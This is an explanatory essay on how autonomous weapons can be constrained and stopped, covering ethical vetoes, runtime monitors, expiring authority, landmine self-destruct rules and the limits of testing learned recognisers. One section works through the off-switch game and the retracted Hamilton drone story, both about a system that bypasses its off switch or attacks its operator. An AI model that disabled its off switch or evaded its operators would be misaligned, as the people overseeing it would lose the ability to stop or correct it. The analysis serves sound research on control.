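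People recognise a surrender partly from what happened just before and what the other soldiers are doing, so better cameras would not entirely solve the problem of recognising one. Whether someone is a civilian can depend on facts that no sensor on the weapon could observe, such as whether a man loading boxes into a truck works for an army or a grocer.

Proportionality is even harder, because it requires weighing civilian harm against a military advantage that depends on the commander's wider plan. Noel Sharkey distinguishes the easy proportionality problem of choosing the weapon and aim point that do the least harm from the hard problem of deciding whether the attack is worth that harm. The governor in Arkin's prototype searches for a solution to the easy problem, but for the hard one it uses a fixed table and a level of military necessity that people assigned to the target beforehand. If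 another unit destroys the bridge ahead of a convoy ten minutes after launch, stopping the convoy may matter much less, but the assigned level stays the same.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias objects to a governor more broadly. He argues that soldiers apply the law of war with discretion, and that a program leaves this discretion out when it treats the law as a set of finished instructions. Programmers still have to decide what "excessive" or "near" means, but they do it years earlier and without seeing the case. This objection is strongest for proportionality and has little force against a rule that a weapon must stop after 40 minutes, which needs no interpretation once a commander has chosen the number.

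Researchers have tried to find measurable substitutes for ethical judgements. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) suggests dividing harm to non-combatants into physical, functional, economic, psychological and social harm, so that simulators can score an AI system's plans. It concedes that some principles may have no satisfactory measure, then assumes that someone has found one. That assumption is reasonable for studying how to combine scores, but it leaves open the question that Sharkey and Matthias raise.

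### A veto for the clear cases

Jason Scholz, an Australian defence scientist, and the ethicist Jai Galliott reply that a weapon can prevent some of the worst mistakes without solving the hard cases. Their minimal ethical AI would leave targeting as it is and add only a veto, which would cancel an attack if the weapon detected something the law clearly protects, such as a red cross, a known hospital or an obvious sign of surrender. They contrast this with a more ambitious machine that would work out the most ethical course of action by itself.

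The proposal's strength is that a veto can only remove attacks. It can be useful without recognising every civilian, and when it misses one, the result is no worse than with no veto. In the example of the weapon searching 100 km² for missile launchers, suppose a veto stopped 30 per cent of wrongful attacks and 3 per cent of correct ones. Expected wrongful attacks would fall from 1.0 to 0.7, and correct ones only from 3.6 to about 3.5. Few of the other measures prevent as many wrongful attacks while stopping so few correct ones.

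This calculation assumes that commanders keep using the weapon in the same way. If they trusted the veto and sent the weapon to places with more civilian traffic, the gain would disappear once traffic was 43 per cent heavier. A veto is therefore safest when added to limits on where the weapon is used and what it can target, and an army that relaxes those limits because it has a veto may cause more harm.

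Enemies could also exploit the veto by painting red crosses on ammunition trucks. This is a serious violation of the law of war, but the veto would give them more reason to do it. An army could respond by limiting the veto to hospitals whose positions are programmed into the weapon, but the veto would then no longer protect an ambulance on the road. Cancelling an attack can also lead to deaths if the target was a launcher about to fire at a city.

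Sharkey's and Matthias's objections still apply to any claim that a veto makes a weapon lawful. The veto may fail to detect a surrender, and an attack it allows may still be disproportionate. Scholz and Galliott argue that the weapon would be better with the veto than without it, which is a much easier claim to defend.

### Designs from 2025 and 2026

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed recent proposal for enforcing orders on board a disconnected military machine, as part of a legal and technical architecture for AI agents of all kinds. A planner would write a mission order in the usual format and pair its paragraphs with rules that a machine can apply. The order would take effect when an officer approved it. A dedicated chip in the aircraft, loaded with the rules before launch, would test each manoeuvre and block any that broke them, with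 or without a communications link. The machine's authority to act would lapse outside the area, time and target class set in the order.

This is close to a runtime monitor with a legal record that would help investigators establish who had authorised what. Blycha and colleagues leave judgements of distinction and proportionality to the commander and the legal officer. They also propose that certain attacks should require separate approvals from designated officers' systems. A weapon without a communications link could not obtain a new approval after launch. Their worked example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains, and they leave lethal weapons to a later paper. Simulations of the wider architecture are under way but have no results yet, and the team has not yet specified how the on-board component should behave when it cannot reach the central system.

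*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) addresses a different problem, which is how a state can use a commercial AI model without letting the supplier determine what its forces may do. Wei and Shu propose surrounding the model with state-owned layers for routing, constraints, approval and records. The design has not been implemented. It forbids model output from triggering an attack without human approval, so a weapon that followed it could not attack once it lost contact. They also warn that a system that simply shuts down whenever its model is unavailable may be safer but is strategically brittle.

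Other work has produced software, though for autonomous systems in general. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) translates social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules into a formal model. A separate program runs the model alongside the autonomous system and steers the system back towards permitted behaviour. The paper includes a validated scenario that other researchers can reuse. *The Alignment Flywheel* also comes with working code, but its evaluation shows that the parts run together and does not measure safety in any particular use. Both are evidence that engineers can separate the enforcement of rules from the system that proposes actions, but neither helps a weapon recognise a civilian.

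### DARPA's ASIMOV programme

DARPA is instead paying for ways to measure how well autonomous weapons follow ethical norms. Its programme, Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV), has seven contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Saab and the University of New South Wales. According to DARPA's *ASIMOV* summary, the programme develops neither autonomous systems nor algorithms for them, so it produces tests rather than controls. Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* gives the programme's length as 24 months and compares its intended measurement scale to the Technology Readiness Levels, which engineers use to rate how mature a technology is.

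Its manager, T. J. Klausutis, called the effort "wildly aspirational" when DARPA (2024) announced the contracts, and said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

One result is REBAR, a benchmark funded by DARPA. Its developers include Kitware, which has a $3.9 million ASIMOV contract, and Duality AI, which makes the Falcon simulator and is also part of the programme (Duality AI, 2025). *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) breaks five Pentagon principles for responsible AI down into 135 pass-or-fail checks that use data a simulator can record. One checks whether a drone detected a particular vehicle. To pass, the drone must detect the vehicle in at least half of the camera frames in which it is visible.

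The benchmark also rates the "ethical difficulty" of each test from 0 to 100. In the vehicle detection example, the rating depends on the time of day, rain, fog and the drone's altitude. These factors make a vehicle harder to see, but they don't make the decision about it ethically harder. By this measure, a clear view of a man who may be surrendering would score as easy. Other tests vary how many civilians are nearby and how close they are, which is more relevant to the legal problem.

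A drone's score can rise when it fails a test, because its score for a run is the difficulty of the easiest test it passed. A separate confidence figure gives the share of tests it passed. In a worked example, a drone passes tests of difficulty 30, 50 and 80 in one run and scores 30. In the next run it fails the easiest test and scores 50. Its average score is 40 with 83 per cent confidence, while a drone that passed every test in both runs would have scored 30 with 100 per cent confidence. A buyer who looked only at the score would prefer the worse drone, so Diller and colleagues report both numbers.

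Adding up scores for different qualities can mislead in a similar way. In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) propose a weighted score for human control of cyber weapons, with illustrative weights and a pass mark of 0.875 for one kind of target. They point out that a weapon could pass with 0.88 despite scoring only 0.6 on people's ability to override it, if it had perfect marks on everything else. They therefore also require a separate check of each quality.

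Diller and colleagues tested REBAR on a simulated quadcopter that searched for targets such as a mobile radar and reported them. They generated 215 configurations that varied in concealment and number of civilians. The drone was good at telling civilians from enemies and usually accomplished its mission. But it often marked targets when bystanders were close, even in the easy configurations, and the team concluded that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely.

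A test of mission success alone would have missed this problem. Since the drone usually recognised the bystanders, a monitor with a simple distance rule could probably have blocked many of the markings. The rule would also have blocked lawful markings, and how many would depend on the distance. Diller and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation cannot show how well the rule would work if an enemy tampered with the drone.

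## Stopping a weapon nobody is supervising

A monitor that blocks a bad attack leaves the weapon active and able to look for another target. To end the mission altogether, an unsupervised weapon needs a built-in rule for stopping, such as turning back when it loses contact or shutting down after an hour.

The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) calls supervision, intervention and the ability to deactivate "absolute minimum requirements" for autonomous weapons. It draws on civilian safety standards, which require that an industrial robot or a self-driving car either can be deactivated by a person or fails safe. An industrial robot is usually harmless once it stops moving, but an armed drone still has to come down somewhere, and an enemy may be trying to make it stop.

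### What a weapon can do when the link fails

A Reaper that loses its link circles or flies home, but some other weapons continue their missions. According to Tan, early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could pursue a target that the operator had selected even after the data link failed. The quadcopters that Ukraine used against Russian airfields in June 2025 could also adjust their flight path after losing the pilot's signal. According to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia's V2U, a loitering munition that appeared in February 2025, can even choose its own targets without a link.

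| Response to a lost link | Danger to civilians | Effect on the mission | What an enemy gains by jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to base | Low, if the weapon can find its way | Lost, but the army can use the weapon again | Cancels the attack |
| Wait for the link | Low while it waits | Delayed, then lost when fuel runs out | Holds off the attack and gets more time to shoot the weapon down |
| Disarm and come down | Falling weight and leftover explosive | Lost, usually with the weapon | Stops the attack and may capture the weapon |
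| Destroy itself | An explosion wherever the weapon happens to be | Lost with the weapon | Destroys the weapon without firing a shot |
| Continue to a target a person chose | Civilians may have arrived since the choice | Mostly preserved | Prevents the operator from calling off the attack |
| Continue searching for targets | Every mistake the weapon makes in choosing targets | Mostly preserved | Ends supervision, but not the attack |

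Each of the safer responses can go wrong. A drone can't fly home if a jammer has also disabled its satellite navigation and it has no other way to find its position. One that waits for 20 minutes and then resumes its attack may be relying on outdated information about the target, so the operator needs to check the target again first. A disarmed drone can reveal its software to whoever recovers it, as the Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia did. Self-destruction prevents this, but over a town it could kill the people the rule was meant to protect. Designers can make the response depend on location, so that a drone destroys itself over the sea and disarms over a city, provided it can still determine its position.

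When a weapon loses communications, continuing to a target that a person chose is very different from searching for a new one. From 2012 to 2023, American policy required designers to ensure that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles would not select new targets by themselves in that situation. The Department of Defense's current directive, 3000.09, doesn't contain that clause. This may change little in practice, because a drone intended to hunt for new targets under jamming would count as an autonomous weapon, and most of those need approval from senior officials.

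The directive does not require weapons to stop whenever they lose contact. It lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure and tells designers to minimise unintended engagements. But it adds that minimising them does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

### An off switch for the enemy

If a weapon stops when it loses its link, anyone with a strong enough jammer can stop it without breaking a code or even seeing the weapon.

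Suppose an army sends out 100 drones that turn back when they lose contact. In exercises, ten turned back because of hills and bad weather, so the army expects 90 to arrive. But the enemy notices the drones turning around and sets up jammers that reach 80 per cent of the remaining 90, so only 18 arrive. The exercises correctly measured the effect of hills and weather, but without an enemy they could not measure how much jamming the rule would encourage.

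A weapon that continues its attack after losing its link removes most of the enemy's reward for jamming, but nobody can recall it. If a ceasefire begins, or a column of refugees turns onto the road, the people who launched the weapon may know within a minute and be unable to stop it. By jamming the link, the enemy has then cut off the only people who could have spared its own civilians. An enemy who understood this would have some reason to leave the link alone, though a soldier with a drone diving at him will probably jam it anyway.

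Deciding whether a weapon should continue after losing contact is easier when little time remains. A drone that locks on at the edge of a portable jammer's range is out of contact for about 11 seconds, and its operator chose the target just before, so letting it continue gives up little control. If a drone loses contact at the start of an hour-long search, letting it continue gives up nearly all control. The army could therefore let a weapon continue without a link for a limited time.

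### Authority that expires

A weapon can be allowed to attack only for a set period after the last valid message from its operators. Each new valid message restarts the period, and if none arrives in time, the weapon stops attacking. Unlike a recall order, which has to reach the weapon, this limit still works when the communication link fails.

It is difficult to choose how long a weapon may go without its link before it stops. In a hypothetical example, an army sends out drones to search for missile launchers for an hour. On one mission, planners have picked the wrong area, and the drone makes a wrongful attack every ten minutes on average. Someone notices the mistake just after the link fails permanently. The other missions are sound, but each drone loses its link three times for ordinary reasons, for an average of five minutes each time. If the lengths of these interruptions follow an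 exponential distribution, the chance that one of them lasts longer than *T* minutes is e^(−T/5). The chance that a sound mission continues through all three is (1 − e^(−T/5))³.

| Authority lasts | Expected wrongful attacks after the link fails on the bad launch | Sound missions that survive three interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 0.2 | 4% |
| 5 minutes | 0.5 | 25% |
| 10 minutes | 1.0 | 65% |
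| 20 minutes | 2.0 | 95% |
| The whole hour | up to 6.0 | 100% |

Cutting the period from 20 minutes to 10 prevents one wrongful attack on each bad launch and ends another 30 per cent of the sound missions. In 100 launches, the army gives up about 30 sound missions to prevent one wrongful attack if one launch is bad, and about 27 to prevent ten if ten are bad. An army can't choose the period sensibly without some idea of how often it sends weapons to the wrong place.

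Much of the loss comes from ending the mission when authority expires. If the drone instead suspends its attacks and circles until an operator renews its authority, it loses an average of 5e^(−T/5) minutes in each interruption. With a five-minute period, it loses about five and a half minutes of the hour, whereas ending missions at expiry would have cut short three-quarters of them. Suspending attacks protects equally well against the bad launch, because nobody who has noticed the mistake will renew the authority. This works only for weapons that can circle, since a missile has to finish its attack or come down.

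An enemy can still stop the weapon by jamming it for longer than the period, but planners can allow for this when they set the period. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone travels almost 1.7 kilometres in a minute, so one minute of authority is more than enough to cross the area that a portable jammer covers. A belt of jamming 20 kilometres deep would take 12 minutes to cross. An army can therefore use a short expiry against small jammers with almost no disadvantage, but under wide-area jamming it must choose between reaching the target and being able to stop the weapon soon.

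The renewal also has to come from an operator who has recent information about the weapon or the area. If a computer sends it automatically, it shows only that the radio works, and if an operator sends it without such information, it is nominal approval again. The messages need protection from forgery too, because an enemy who could copy old renewals might keep a drone attacking after its owners had tried to stop it.

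The GGE on LAWS draft, written in Geneva in December 2025, was much less specific. It called on states to ensure that people can deactivate autonomous weapons "in a timely manner", "and/or" that the weapons have mechanisms that destroy or disable them. The "or" would permit a weapon that nobody can recall if it had a timer, and the draft set no maximum for the timer. China has proposed that being impossible to terminate should be one characteristic of unacceptable weapons. The draft was never binding, and the states' conference in November 2026 did not produce a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

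### The landmine precedent

Militaries have little experience of stopping autonomous weapons that nobody is supervising. The ICRC's 2019 paper cites a count of 49 weapon systems that met its definition of autonomous, but operators supervise almost all such weapons. Landmines are a better precedent because they stay active after soldiers leave, and states have already agreed on how quickly some of them must stop working.

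The rules are in *Amended Protocol II* (1996), the part of the CCW that covers mines. It entered into force in December 1998 and has 107 parties, according to the United Nations' status page for the protocol. The protocol defines three ways a mine can stop working. Self-destruction blows the mine up, self-neutralization uses a mechanism to make it inoperable, and self-deactivation happens when a part it needs, such as a battery, runs out for good.

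Anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery must have both self-destruction and self-deactivation features. Manufacturers must design and build them so that no more than 10 per cent fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

The second figure is a hundred times stricter because the two mechanisms back each other up. If they fail independently and a tenth of the mines fail to destroy themselves, the battery has to disable 99 per cent of those, so neither mechanism needs to be extremely reliable. But a manufacturing fault that affected both could leave far more mines live than calculated, just as a shared software fault could defeat a hundred autonomous weapons at once.

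Designers of autonomous weapons could copy this combination by giving a drone a timer that ends its mission and, in case the timer fails, a fuse that cannot fire once a small separate battery is flat. This backup wouldn't depend on the drone's software or on a radio message. The drone would still contain explosive, and a farmer who found it on the ground would have no easy way to tell that the fuse was dead.

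The protocol requires these mechanisms only in some cases. An army that lays anti-personnel mines by hand may use ones that never expire, as long as it fences and monitors the minefield and clears it before leaving. It can therefore choose between supervision and expiry, much as in the Geneva draft. The protocol also allows certain directional mines to go unfenced for up to 72 hours if they are right beside the unit that placed them and soldiers keep civilians away.

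A government could also postpone the standards for up to nine years for mines it already had, although it had to meet part of them in the meantime. Belarus cited this provision in a 2004 declaration, according to Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database.

The protocol is much weaker for scattered anti-vehicle mines. It requires self-destruction or self-neutralization, with a backup, only "to the extent feasible", and the mines must stop working when they no longer serve their military purpose. It gives no percentage and no number of days. When states later tried to agree on tighter rules for these mines, one of the most controversial issues was how long they may stay active. The phrase "in a timely manner" has the same weakness, because the army using the weapon would decide what counts as timely.

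It is harder to say how well real mines met the standards, which cover design and construction. The protocol requires armies to record how many mines they scatter and when the mines should destroy themselves, but not to count and publish the failures. After the 1991 Gulf War, clearance teams in Kuwait found American scattered mines that should already have destroyed themselves. Those mines were older than the standards, and a failure rate can be calculated from the leftover mines only if someone knows how many fell in the same place. The protocol is therefore good evidence that states can agree on numerical limits for when a weapon must stop, but only weak evidence that mines in the field do stop on time.

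A mine that fully meets the standard can still kill a child on its second day, because expiry limits how long a weapon is dangerous but does not make it more selective. Most states apparently thought expiry was not enough, since the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines made no exception for those that destroy themselves. An autonomous weapon may be more selective than a mine, depending on its target profile, and would then do less harm before it expires.

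### Could a weapon have reason to avoid being stopped?

A mine cannot interfere with its own timer, but a goal-seeking system, which compares possible actions by how well they serve an objective, might have a reason to. If it can't achieve its objective after being switched off, actions that keep it switched on will usually score better, even if it has no instinct for survival.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, set out when this reasoning holds. Their model has a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is *U*, and it has only a probability distribution for *U*. It can do one of three things:

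- act at once and bypass the human, which yields *U*
- propose the action and wait, in which case the human either allows it, yielding *U*, or switches the robot off, yielding 0
- switch itself off, yielding 0

The robot's incentive to wait is the difference between the value of waiting and the value of its best alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead. A perfectly rational human allows every action with positive value and stops every action with negative value. Δ is then never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad. In that case the robot does best to leave its off switch alone, because the human will use the switch only when stopping is better.

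As an invented example, suppose the robot estimates a 90 per cent chance that an attack is worth 10 and a 10 per cent chance that it is worth −50. Acting at once is worth 9 − 5 = 4 on average. Waiting for a rational human is worth 9, because the human stops the bad attacks, so Δ is 5. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth 9 − 14*e*, and acting at once is better when *e* exceeds about 36 per cent. If the robot were certain that the attack was worth 10, it would bypass the switch if there were any chance of the human choosing wrongly.

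The result assumes that the robot's objective is whatever the human actually values, and that the robot is genuinely uncertain what that is. It also assumes that the human is at least roughly rational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. Finally, the game has only one round, and the human's decision is the robot's only source of further information. If the robot could learn about *U* in some other way, it might disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself.

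Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would defer more but accomplish less. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from, so it could be large for a weapon that can choose among many targets and routes.

Later papers relaxed some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out what the robot will do for any distribution of beliefs and any pattern of human error, since the normal distributions in the original paper are often unrealistic. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) lets the human and the machine each see only part of the situation. The machine may then have reason to disable its switch even if the human is perfectly rational. A drone and its operator often have different information, because the drone's camera picks up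 things the operator can't see and the operator has heard reports the drone hasn't received.

Jamming also weakens the incentive to wait. In the original model, a switch that goes off at random gives the robot no information about whether its action is good, so the robot gains nothing by waiting. A jammer has a similar effect if the weapon treats silence as an order to stop. With the numbers above and a rational operator, waiting is worth 9(1 − *q*) when an enemy blocks the reply with probability *q*. Once *q* is above 56 per cent, the robot does better by acting alone. A goal-seeking weapon would have the same reason as the army that built it to carry on under jamming.

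### The drone that did not kill its operator

In 2023 many people heard that something like this had already happened. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone whose task was to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human giving the final go-ahead. According to PolitiFact's account of the talk, training had reinforced destroying the sites, so the drone attacked its operator when refused permission. After it was trained not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communication tower the operator was using.

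No such simulation took place. On 2 June 2023 the society added a notice saying that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* quotes Hamilton as saying, "We've never run that experiment". The South China Morning Post's *US colonel backtracks on claim that AI drone killed human operator* also reported the retraction, but the original claim had already spread widely.

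The story is therefore not evidence of how any weapon behaves, but as a thought experiment it makes a reasonable point about training. If a system is rewarded only for destroying missile sites, an operator who refuses permission is an obstacle, and forbidding one way around that obstacle leaves others open. The imagined drone doesn't fit the assumptions of the off-switch game, because it is certain that destroying the site is good and learns nothing from the refusal. It also has very few other restrictions. A separate monitor that blocked attacks on anything except a missile site would have protected both the operator and the tower, if it recognised them correctly.

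For a real weapon to behave this way, its software would have to connect the operator's orders with its chance of success, infer that attacking a person or a tower would stop those orders, and be free to attack. Neither a Harpy nor a terminal-guidance kit plans ways to get around its operator, and according to the ICRC, the autonomous weapons in service in 2019 generally used simple, rule-based software. If a present weapon continues when it should stop, it is much more likely that someone programmed it to ignore a lost link or that a timer failed.

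The off-switch game is more relevant to systems that plan. Tan describes what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI systems would plan, test and carry out actions in several steps. Such a system might have a reason to avoid being shut down, and might be able to avoid it if it could change the weapon's settings. The game's remedy is to give the machine the right amount of uncertainty about what people want, but nobody knows how to measure that amount for a battlefield. It would be easier to put the timer and the fuse battery on a separate circuit that the planning software cannot reach.

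## Machine learning and the limits of testing

Planners who draw a search area, engineers who write a monitor's rules and designers who set a timer all have to predict how the weapon will behave. This is fairly easy for a Harpy, because it compares radar signals with a library that people wrote and can read. Many newer weapons recognise targets with software that has learned from examples. Nobody wrote the rules this software follows, and engineers can learn very little from reading its millions of numbers, so people predict its behaviour mainly by testing it.

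### How a learned recogniser decides

The recogniser receives a camera image as a grid of numbers. It is usually a neural network, a program that multiplies these numbers by adjustable weights, combines the results over many layers and outputs a score for each class of object. Engineers give the network labelled pictures, and a training algorithm, rather than a person, adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the correct class scores higher.

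A common final step, softmax, turns the scores into confidences that add up to 100 per cent. If z_k is the score for class k, the confidence in that class is

p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ e^(z_j)

where the sum runs over every class the network knows. Take an invented network that knows launchers, trucks and buses and scores an object at 6, 2 and 1. Its confidence that the object is a launcher is about 98 per cent, and a weapon with a 95 per cent threshold would attack. Scores of 1, −3 and −4 give exactly the same confidence, because only the differences between scores matter. The network can therefore be nearly certain about an object that resembles nothing it knows, as long as the object resembles a launcher slightly more than a truck. Engineers can add a class for unfamiliar objects, but the network has to learn that class too, from whatever unfamiliar objects they thought to include.

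Training can lead a neural network to rely on any feature that separates the classes, even one unrelated to the target. If most of the tank pictures show a desert and most of the truck pictures show roads, the network may treat sand as a sign of a tank. Testing it on more pictures from the same collection will not reveal the mistake, because most of the tanks in those pictures are also on sand.

### Changed conditions

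Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a learned system was trained and tested and those in which it is used. Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an example, which the news site Defense One reported in 2021. An experimental recognition system had been trained to find a missile viewed at an angle by one sensor. On images of several missiles seen from almost directly overhead, it was right only about 25 per cent of the time, but its confidence was 90 per cent. A strict confidence threshold gives little protection against this kind of failure because confidence stays high while accuracy falls.

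Weather can have a similar effect. Bloomberg reported in 2024 on soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps who used Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in images. People identified tanks correctly 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent, but Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in snow. When the software misses a tank, the army loses a chance to attack it, but no civilians are harmed. To work out the danger to civilians, planners would also need to know how often Maven mistook something else for a tank in snow, which Bloomberg did not report.

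Broader training can greatly reduce the drop in accuracy. In 2021 OpenAI researchers compared two image-recognition systems that both scored 76.2 per cent on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects at odd angles and in unexpected places, the older network fell to 32.6 per cent, while CLIP, which had learned from 400 million captioned images, scored 72.3 per cent. An army could not have predicted this difference from the ImageNet scores alone.

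Recognition has improved since those tests, though armed forces seldom publish current figures. Training data is also harder to find for military targets than it was for CLIP, because the internet does not contain millions of infrared images of a rare, camouflaged enemy launcher.

### Deception and learning

A recogniser has to cope with enemies who look for its weaknesses, as well as with conditions such as snow. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes American Marines who spent six days walking around a robot while DARPA engineers trained it to detect people. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed up as a fir tree. All eight succeeded. The robot had learned what walking people look like, whereas a human guard would almost certainly have noticed a moving box with people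 giggling inside it.

Armies can do the same to a weapon. Russia has laid car tyres on the wings of parked bombers, and Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that this made it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise an aircraft. Deception can also create false targets. Kevin Eykholt and colleagues showed in 2018 that a few black and white stickers could make a network read a stop sign as a speed limit sign in 85 per cent of the video frames from a moving car. They designed the stickers with full knowledge of the network. An enemy would normally lack that knowledge, unless it had recovered a weapon with unencrypted software, like the one that came down in Zaporizhzhia.

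Deception makes an average error rate much less informative. A recogniser might fail in only one in 10,000 randomly chosen test situations. But if an enemy finds a situation in which it fails and can reproduce that situation with paint or netting, the recogniser may fail almost every time it is used against that enemy.

A weapon that learned during its mission could in principle adapt to such tricks, but its weights would no longer be the ones people had tested. It would also have no reliable way to check whether it had identified targets correctly. If it mistook a civilian truck for a launcher and treated that as a confirmed example, it would become more likely to make the same mistake with the next truck. Directive 3000.09 requires new testing when machine learning changes how a system operates, which an unsupervised weapon cannot undergo in flight. Armies can freeze the weights before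 launch and retrain between missions, but every update then needs testing, and a unit facing new decoys may not want to wait for it.

### What a clean test record proves

Let each trial have the same probability *p* of failure, and let the trials be independent. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians find the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate by asking which value of *p* would give a clean record only 5 per cent of the time:

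(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 such trials, and more if the system fails in any of them.

| Failures during the test | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 30,000 |
| 1 | about 47,000 |
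| 2 | about 63,000 |

A weapon also has to be much better than the standard to have a good chance of passing. One that fails on average once in 10,000 trials would get through 30,000 without a failure only 5 per cent of the time. One that fails once in 100,000 would do so 74 per cent of the time. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same calculation to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016) and found that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

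Weapons testers can save time by counting encounters instead of flights. In the earlier invented example, a weapon passes 50 civilian vehicles on each flight over 100 km², so 600 flights with the warhead removed would provide 30,000 encounters. But vehicles on the same flight share the same light, weather and landscape, so their results are not independent. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between encounters on one flight, a standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9. The 30,000 encounters are then equivalent to only about 5,100 independent ones, and if the weapon has no failures, testers can conclude that its failure rate is below about 1 in 1,700.

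Simulation is far cheaper than live testing, and a computer can run 30,000 encounters overnight. But a simulation includes only the conditions its programmers thought of, and a simulated truck may lack the details that would confuse a real camera. The REBAR tests of a simulated quadcopter used 215 configurations. If the quadcopter had passed all of them, the upper bound on its failure rate would still have been about 1.4 per cent, and that bound would have applied only to situations drawn from the same mix.

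### Why the bound fails in combat

The bound applies only if the trials resemble the conditions of use, and the enemy has a reason to make sure they don't. He chooses where to fight, keeps some equipment hidden until war begins, and changes his behaviour once he has seen how the weapon works. Civilians also change their behaviour, for example by driving at night without lights or tying mattresses to the roofs of their cars.

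A weapon that has passed the full test can still fail much more often in war than the test suggested if a few of the objects it meets are unlike those in the trials. Suppose 5 per cent are different, and the weapon wrongly attacks one in ten of them. Its overall failure rate is then about 1 in 200, some 50 times the rate the test appeared to guarantee. Another 30,000 trials under the old conditions would not have revealed this. Testers would have done better to spend the time looking for unfamiliar conditions, for instance by paying a team of soldiers to try to fool the weapon.

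Testing is still valuable. It can show that a weapon is unreliable, which takes far fewer trials than showing that it is reliable. It can also identify the conditions in which a weapon works reliably. A navy that has tested a weapon's recogniser on thousands of ships in open water knows little about how it will behave in a harbour, but it can keep the weapon out of harbours.

### Copies that fail together

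In February 2007, American F-22 fighters flying from Hawaii to Japan lost their navigation and some of their communications as they crossed the International Date Line. Because every aircraft had the same software, the crossing triggered the same fault in all of them. The pilots followed their refueling tankers back to Hawaii. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in much the same way.

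Soldiers differ in training, temperament and what they notice, so they seldom all make the same mistake at once. Copies of an image-recognition model have identical weights, so they all make the same decision about the same image. Flying a hundred copies over one test range therefore teaches testers little more about the software than flying one copy a hundred times, though it may reveal a hardware fault in one aircraft, such as a loose cable.

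An army could buy recognisers from different suppliers and attack only when they agree. How much this helps depends on how independent their errors are. John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in 1986 in which 27 programmers separately wrote software to the same specification. The researchers ran every version on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their errors were independent, apparently because people find the same parts of a problem difficult. Two networks that learned from similar pictures may make the same mistakes for a similar reason.

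### Accidents in complex systems

Scharre built a wider argument on these problems in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), written for the think tank CNAS. He drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and concluded that some accidents are "normal". Such accidents happen in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody foresaw and where one failure leads to the next too quickly for people to step in. Better components and more safety devices don't remove the risk, and may add new interactions. If Hawley's account is right, the second Patriot shooting in 2003 fits this description, because a standby order that commanders had introduced as a precaution caused the missile to launch.

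Scharre is mainly concerned with the harm a weapon could do before people regain control of it. That harm is much greater when nobody can stop the weapon after its first wrong attack and every copy has the same fault. Opposing weapons may also react to each other in ways that neither side could have tested, because armies don't share their software with their enemies.

Some organisations run dangerous, complicated systems with very few accidents. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other Berkeley researchers studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control in the 1980s and called them high-reliability organisations. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme has perhaps the best record. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. After the last of these, the Thresher, it began to certify the materials and workmanship of every part that keeps the sea out or helps a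 submarine surface in an emergency. At the earlier rate it would have lost about 20 more submarines since then, but it has lost one, the Scorpion in 1968, which was not certified.

Scharre discusses this record in *Army of None* and replies that such organisations depend on skilled people who notice small problems and improvise, and on constant practice under realistic conditions. An unsupervised weapon has nobody aboard to improvise, and although a carrier crew launches and recovers aircraft every day, no army gets that much practice at fighting a major war.

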